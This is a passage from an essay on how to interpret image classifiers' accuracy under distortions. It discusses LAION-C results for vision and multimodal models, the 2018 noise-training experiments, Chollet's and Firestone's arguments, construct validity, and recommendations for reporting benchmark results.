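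Neither experiment removed noisy or blurred photographs. Doing so would be the closest web-scale counterpart to the 2018 experiment, but it would be harder to carry out, because blur comes in every degree and a sorting program would need a cutoff. Li and colleagues instead made distortions that the web was unlikely to contain.

### LAION-C: six distortions made to be new

Li and colleagues chose their distortions for being rare on the web and for disturbing different cues, such as texture, colour and edges:

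| Distortion | What it does to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar average colour |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short, bent line segments |
| Glitched | shifts strips sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the picture with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars |
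| Stickers | covers it with up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs |

They applied each distortion at five levels to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, for a total of 131,040 test images. They made the strongest level hard enough to reduce either people or a mid-sized vision transformer to chance accuracy. At that level, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

Nineteen students provided the human scores, completing 600 trials each, or 11,400 in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 ms in the earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to choose a class. They practised only on distortions that were not in the test, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. These conditions address much of the objection that such brief viewing in the earlier experiments put people at a disadvantage.

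Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that take text and images. The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA-02 is a vision transformer trained on 38 million images, while the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
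|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
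| All six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

EVA-02 beat the average person on every distortion. It did worse than the best person on Mosaic, about as well on Vertical Lines and Glitched, and far better on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes, which account for nearly all of its overall lead. EVA-G, a larger related model, had the highest overall score, 67.5%, but did worse than EVA-02 on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, people beat every model.

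The 55.2% for the "best person" averages the top scores of different people. Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. Each top score also comes from about 300 trials, which gives it a sampling error of nearly three points. Gaps as small as those on Vertical Lines and Glitched therefore mean little, but the gaps of 30 points on Luminance Checkerboard and 36 on Geometric Shapes are much larger than this error.

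The models also differed greatly from one another, even at equal accuracy on ordinary photographs. Two mid-sized vision transformers scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet. On Glitched images, the first scored 35.8% and the second 62.0%. The first had trained on two billion web images and the second on the full ImageNet collection of 21,000 classes, so the web data had not guaranteed an advantage. (The second model also divides pictures into smaller patches, which may have helped.)

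### How new the distortions are

LAION-C is a better test than ImageNet-C only if its distortions are less familiar. Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that they are. First, the search found ImageNet-C's distortions in LAION-400M. Second, models that do uniformly well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C do much worse, and vary more, on LAION-C. Third, the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far apart two collections of images are in a network's features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

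The search is good evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it does not establish that LAION-C is new. Glitch effects and photo mosaics are popular enough to have their own software, and Li and colleagues based their glitches on a publicly available program, though they argue that theirs are more intense. Low accuracy is also ambiguous evidence, because a distortion can be hard without being new. A photograph with 92% of its object covered would be hard even for a model that had trained on millions of stickers. The distance between collections is the most direct of the three measurements, but a stronger distortion of a familiar type would presumably increase it too. Together, the three measurements make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. How unfamiliar it is to any one model is unknown, especially for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose training data are not public.

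Familiarity can also come from the training method. The EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may have prepared them for partly covered images. If so, Geometric Shapes and Stickers were not entirely new to them, although no training image had been deliberately covered in stars and circles.

Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. They took a very large vision transformer, trained on two billion web images and on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, while its accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The size of the gain on Stickers is uncertain, because the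 paper's figures for the five levels average 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after. The two sets of figures agree much better for Mosaic.

So even a model with web-scale training improved a lot when trained on the exact distortion, just as ResNet-50 did in 2018. Li and colleagues do not report holding any of the six distortions out of this fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether training on Mosaic and Stickers would have helped or harmed accuracy on Glitched. They could have tested this by fine-tuning six copies of the model, each on five distortions, and testing each copy on the sixth. This would repeat the 2018 test of varied training with a far better starting model, and the outcome is hard to guess.

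A model can score well on LAION-C without seeing the object. When the object is almost wholly covered, a model may rely on visible scraps of background, such as water around a boat, and Li and colleagues think that some of the models did so. They also compared the models' mistakes with people's and found error consistency from 0 to about 0.4 (a figure caption in the paper gives 0.15 to 0.45), from which they conclude that the models use different strategies from people. However, only one person viewed each picture, so agreement between people on these images was not measured. In the experiments with children and adults, error consistency between people of different ages was 0.36. A model at 0.4 might therefore agree with a person about as well as another person would, though a model near 0 clearly uses a different strategy.

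### Multimodal models from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are closer to what most people now use than the models that did best on LAION-C. They classified 48,000 of the images, using a prompt that briefly described the 16 classes and told them to name one. Overall, GPT-4o roughly matched the composite "best person", and Gemini scored slightly above the average person. Both scored below the average person on Glitched and Mosaic, Gemini by 25 and 16 points respectively.

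When Li and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, the explanations included details that weren't there. Gemini mistook a chair under a mild Mosaic distortion for a fruit, "possibly an apple", because of its red and green colours. GPT-4o called a fruit a butterfly because several of the tiny photographs in the mosaic showed butterflies. On Stickers, both models tended to name what was on the stickers. A person may make such a mistake at the strongest distortion levels, but is unlikely to at the mildest. These results date from 2024 (GPT-4o was the August version), and much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores should not be taken to represent current models.

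Other tests of multimodal models have used more ordinary distortions. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to select suitable distortions for six kinds of image, including medical scans, traffic scenes and satellite pictures. They tested CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, although ALIGN was trained on over a billion image-text pairs and CLIP on 400 million. More web data evidently does not ensure more robustness when the data and the network differ in other ways. The ranking also depended on the kind of image, as SigLIP did better than CLIP in some of the specialised fields.

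*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, March 2026) tested two models small enough to run on a single graphics card, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M. On 100 images that both had handled correctly, moderate Gaussian blur made each model fail on three. With so few images, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, so the test can't establish that the two are equally robust. Further runs suggested that storing Qwen's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, lowered its score under blur by about three points, which is again only three images. Erol also cites a larger benchmark, with 14 distortions and seven sets of tasks, that found only a weak correlation between multimodal models' accuracy and their robustness. The linear relationship between the two in ImageNet models may therefore not hold for multimodal ones. The small loss under blur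 is also expected of models trained on web pictures, where blur is common, and it doesn't show how they would perform on a distortion absent from their training data.

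## What a score on distorted images is evidence of

People sometimes treat a high score on distorted images as evidence of good vision in general. For the 2018 network that trained on uniform noise, the argument runs like this:

1. The network recognises objects in uniform noise more accurately than people do.
2. A test in uniform noise measures the ability to recognise objects under distortion.
3. Whoever scores higher on a test has more of the ability it measures.
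4. So the network has more of this ability than people, and to that extent better general vision.

The network recognizes images in uniform noise more accurately than people do, at least untrained people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But "under distortion" can mean under uniform noise or under distortions in general. The test measures the first ability well, which supports a conclusion only about uniform noise. A conclusion about distortions in general would be important, but the test doesn't measure that ability in a network that trained on uniform noise.

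Geirhos and colleagues trained eleven of their twenty networks on uniform noise, alone or with other distortions. All eleven beat people on it, with accuracies from 71.5% to 89.8%. If those scores reflected a general ability, the same networks should have done at least fairly well in salt-and-pepper noise. Only the one that had also trained on salt-and-pepper noise did. The other ten scored between 5.4% and 13.6% there, and the network with the highest score in uniform noise was at chance in salt-and-pepper noise.

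The same test may well measure something more general in people, who had not trained on it. So the claim that a higher score means more ability fails too, because it compares a narrow skill in the network with a broader one in people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes this point about chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, but a chess program can win without them.

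Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes the general form of the mistake. An argument from a benchmark score to a broad claim is usually a chain of inferences, and good evidence for each inference doesn't guarantee that they connect. If $\text{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence justifies inference $C$, then

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

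where $C_2 \circ C_1$ means making inference $C_1$ and then $C_2$. Here, $C_1$ goes from the network's score to its accuracy on further photographs in uniform noise, and a test set supports it. $C_2$ goes from accuracy in uniform noise to accuracy under other distortions. Whatever support it has comes from people, so it can't take over where an inference about a network ends.

One objection is that this adds nothing to Kane's theory of educational testing, which already required support for every assumption in such an argument. Reynolds agrees that Kane's theory has no gap here. But Kane's rule that a chain of inferences is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if the inferences form a chain, and in AI the evidence often comes from separate studies that nobody designed to fit together.

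More test images in uniform noise would not help either. Reynolds compares the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, "recognises objects in noise" and "recognises objects in uniform noise" both fit every result from a uniform-noise test.

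### When the in-distribution score is enough

Chollet accepts that a score on a task is a good measure if and only if that task is the end goal. Suppose a factory camera photographs bottles in a closed box under a fixed lamp, and its sensor always produces the same noise. If a network is right on 95% of 10,000 fresh images from this camera, it will keep getting about 95% right, with a sampling error of about 0.2 points. If an employee doing the same job gets 90% right, the network is better at the job, even if the employee can also recognise bottles in conditions the camera never meets, such as a snowstorm.

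This inference depends on the noise staying the same. The noise depends on the factory, not the network, so someone has to check it from time to time. For example, pixels on an ageing sensor can get stuck at black or white, which is a mild form of salt-and-pepper noise. The tumour networks that failed at a new hospital show how much can go wrong when conditions change.

### Ranking the same network in three ways

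Most benchmarks test several distortions and report the average, which can hide a complete failure on one of them. An example is the 2018 network that trained on every other distortion but not on uniform noise. The table compares it with people in the eight conditions for which there are human data.

| Test images | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 94.8% |
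| Low contrast | 47.6% | 90.9% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 91.4% |
| High-pass filtering | 48.5% | 74.7% |
| Phase noise | 57.4% | 82.9% |
| Rotation | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| Uniform noise (not in training) | 45.6% | 11.0% |
| Average of the eight | 62.8% | 77.7% |
| Minimum of the eight | 45.6% | 11.0% |

The network scores almost 15 points higher than people on the average, but almost 35 points lower on either the minimum or the held-out score.

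The average depends on how many unfamiliar distortions the test includes. Over the seven familiar conditions, the network averages 87.2% and people 65.3%. The network's lead would shrink if uniform noise made up more of the test, but it would disappear only when uniform noise reached about 39% of the images. A benchmark could therefore rank the network above people even if a third of the images had a distortion on which the network nearly always fails.

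The minimum shows the weakness here only because uniform noise is one of the tested conditions. The other network with varied training, which was not trained on salt-and-pepper noise, beat people in all eight conditions. Its average of 84.9% and minimum of 71.5% both put it well ahead, but it scored 13.6% in salt-and-pepper noise, which isn't among the eight. The minimum also becomes useless if the test includes distortions so strong that everyone is at chance.

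Of the three scores, only the held-out one directly measures performance on something new. But it comes from a single type of noise that was especially hard for these networks, so it can't establish that people would also outperform them on other unfamiliar distortions. It also leaves out the network's strengths, which make it the better choice for someone who expects only the seven familiar conditions.

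### Failure is not proof of inability

A reader who sees a score of 6.2% can make the opposite error and conclude that the network has learned nothing that helps with salt-and-pepper noise. Firestone (2020) warns against this in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using a distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They seem to know that things fall but lack the motor control to act on that knowledge.

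Firestone suggests removing such obstacles before drawing conclusions, for example by giving machines human limits or people machine limits. In one of his examples, Elsayed and colleagues computed small changes to photographs that would fool networks even when the images first passed through a model of the human retina. An altered photograph of a cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it only briefly. Firestone suspects that human-like eyesight might also help networks handle noise, since a network trained with little fine detail would not come to depend on it. Yin and colleagues' filter reduced fine detail in roughly this way but raised accuracy under noise by only about 5 points, so the difference in eyesight can't be the main obstacle.

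Other problems may have lowered the accuracy of the 2018 specialist networks, such as out-of-date batch normalisation statistics or a strong bias towards one answer. Until someone tests for these, we know from the 6.2% accuracy that the network as it stands is useless on images with salt-and-pepper noise, but we don't know why.

The meaning of a score depends on how much help the network gets. Firestone says that training on Stylized-ImageNet showed that networks could classify by shape all along but hadn't needed to. By that standard, the network trained on uniform noise could also recognise objects in salt-and-pepper noise, because a network of the same design learns to do so with the right training. But this shows that the design can learn the task, not that the trained network can already do it. Training with labelled examples gives a network new knowledge, so a test of what a trained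 network can already do has to leave them out.

The distinction could also become an excuse for any failure. Firestone answers that some failures persist even after researchers remove the likely obstacles. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees had the wrong vocal tract for speech taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, but he still didn't learn its grammar. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. In one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The task had only two possible answers and the pictures were plain, so Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the competence.

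*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. Neither passing nor failing one test settles whether a model has an ability. For example, a model may be unable to answer a question in the required format but still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Similarly, an image classifier that always answers "bottle" may have some knowledge that its scores don't reflect.

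An engineer who has to install the network as it is can ignore all this, because only its performance matters. But someone who wants to repair the network needs to know whether new statistics would be enough or it has to be retrained.

### Skill relative to experience

Chollet proposes to judge a system by how efficiently it learns, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a table that stores situations with the right responses and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table can do well at any task for which its developers can generate unlimited data. But it never gets better at generalising, because its rule for finding the most similar entry stays the same.

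In simplified form, Chollet's measure of intelligence is an average over tasks of

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the information in the system before it starts learning. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the simplest rule that fits the training data falls short on the test. The uniform-noise specialist has high skill on uniform noise, but this counts for little because the test resembles the training data and the training was very long. Salt-and-pepper noise is much harder to generalise to, and the specialist has no skill on it.

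Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new to the system and those that are also new to its developers. Salt-and-pepper noise was new to the 2018 specialist but not to the researchers, who could have prepared the network for it. Developers have known the distortions in ImageNet-C since 2019. Even those who don't train on them can choose alterations that happen to help, as the developers of AugMix may have done.

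This account explains why the specialists' scores are unimpressive, but it does not give a number for comparing them with people. Chollet admits that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. A person with decades of visual experience and a network that starts from random weights have very different priors. The closest attempt at such a comparison is Jang and Tong's experiment, in which people and networks learned from the same noisy pictures, but the networks had already been trained on ImageNet and the people had a lifetime of visual experience.

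Researchers also disagree about whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Robustness seems even less likely to reduce to efficient learning. A model that recognises objects under every distortion it will ever meet is robust in the sense that matters to its users, even if it needed billions of training images. Efficiency is more useful for predicting what will happen when relevant training images run out.

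In vision, the best models' results on LAION-C make it harder to defend Chollet's 2019 conclusion that deep learning models generalise only locally, to new examples of what they have trained on. However, nobody knows exactly how new the LAION-C distortions were to those models.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because no test measures a trait such as intelligence directly. They call the degree to which a test score is evidence about the trait construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to AI benchmarks and name robustness as one of the abstract qualities that need it. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0%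 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures may not apply to vision benchmarks, and they depend partly on judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review covered only papers from leading conferences, so it left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

One standard check on a test is convergent validity, meaning agreement with other tests of the same thing. Tests of recognition in noise fail this check badly on the eleven networks that trained on uniform noise, though they might pass on a different set of models. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on the same ordinary photographs often keep nearly the same ranking when the test images come from a different distribution. In such a group, a model's score on one test can be a fair guide to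 its score on another, but this breaks down when the group includes a model that trained on one of the tests. Chollet points out that intelligence tests are designed for people who haven't practised for them, and that this condition is hard to enforce for machines.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that establishing convergent validity requires a test already known to be valid, and that AI has few, if any. The paper instead groups 56 benchmarks by what they are meant to measure and checks whether results agree more within groups than between them. This avoids relying on any single benchmark, but a whole group could still share a flaw. If every robustness benchmark used noise and blur, for example, their results might all agree and still be little evidence of how well a model recognizes mosaics.

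Researchers disagree about how much this damages existing benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the lack of evidence for validity makes many of them "largely useless". This is too strong for benchmarks like ImageNet-C, because a test may be valid even if nobody has shown that it is, and a score can be valid for one purpose and not for another, as in the factory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues more moderately that a score measures at best how well a model does on one dataset and one learning problem, and that any further conclusion needs assumptions that researchers should state. With such assumptions, it argues, results on ImageNet can support conclusions about progress in research.

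*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the idea of construct validity will help only if researchers apply the formal models of measurement theory to benchmark results. Bean and colleagues recommend choosing test items that represent the whole range of the task. Researchers can do this, at least roughly, for photographs of dogs, but not for distortions, because nobody has a list of all possible distortions or knows how much each should count. No statistical model removes this obstacle. An average over eight or fifteen distortions therefore reflects only the ones the designers thought of. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms from several disciplines, reports that validity problems are most serious when a benchmark is presented as a measure of general capabilities, as benchmarks of "robustness to distortions" are.

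### What to report

Developers should disclose which distortions were in the training data, including those that training programs add automatically. This is easy for a network trained on ImageNet with a known list of alterations, though the names alone may not be enough, because distortions with different names can look alike, as posterization and JPEG compression do. Disclosure is much harder for web-scale models, because nobody has a full list of the distortions in hundreds of millions of web images and many companies keep their data secret. Developers could at least search the data for each distortion in the test and publish what they find, although a search can't easily show that a distortion is absent.

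Researchers should also report accuracy on held-out distortions separately, with one figure for each type. The main limit is that a held-out distortion doesn't stay new once the test is public, because developers can train on it or favour methods that do well on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that distortions new to models trained on web-scale data may have to be highly artificial. A model's accuracy on photographs covered in stars and circles may not predict its accuracy on photographs taken through a scratched lens.

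Any claim to beat people needs human data for the same images and conditions. Such data take a long time to collect. At their usual pace, the trials of the 2018 study would have taken about 51 hours, not counting breaks or practice. Human scores also need a description of who took part and under what conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* advises researchers to design human tests around the differences between people and algorithms, such as human fatigue. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve the puzzles in a benchmark by Chollet, warns that its averages describe online workers paid at a given rate. Higher rewards for correct answers or more time pressure might have changed those averages. A human score, like a model's, measures performance under particular conditions, which a single figure for "human level" hides.

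Finally, researchers who train on chosen distortions should publish the full table of scores for every training set and test condition. As Reynolds shows, an average can't replace it, because very different sets of results can have the same average, and a reader who has only the average can't recover the result that matters for a particular use. The comparisons in this section needed the 180 network scores in the 2018 table. But a full table quickly gets expensive. Fifteen distortions require fifteen specialised networks and 225 tests, plus another fifteen networks to leave out each distortion once. Hardly anyone could afford this for a web-scale model, so its developers can usually provide only a single row.

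Even a full table doesn't show which images a model got wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for results on every test item, partly because it is hard to check what a benchmark measures without them. Geirhos and colleagues released their data from individual trials, which let Caglar and colleagues study the networks' confusions years later. But publishing the test images along with the results makes the images more likely to end up in the next model's training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private for this reason, though outsiders then can't check results on those items.
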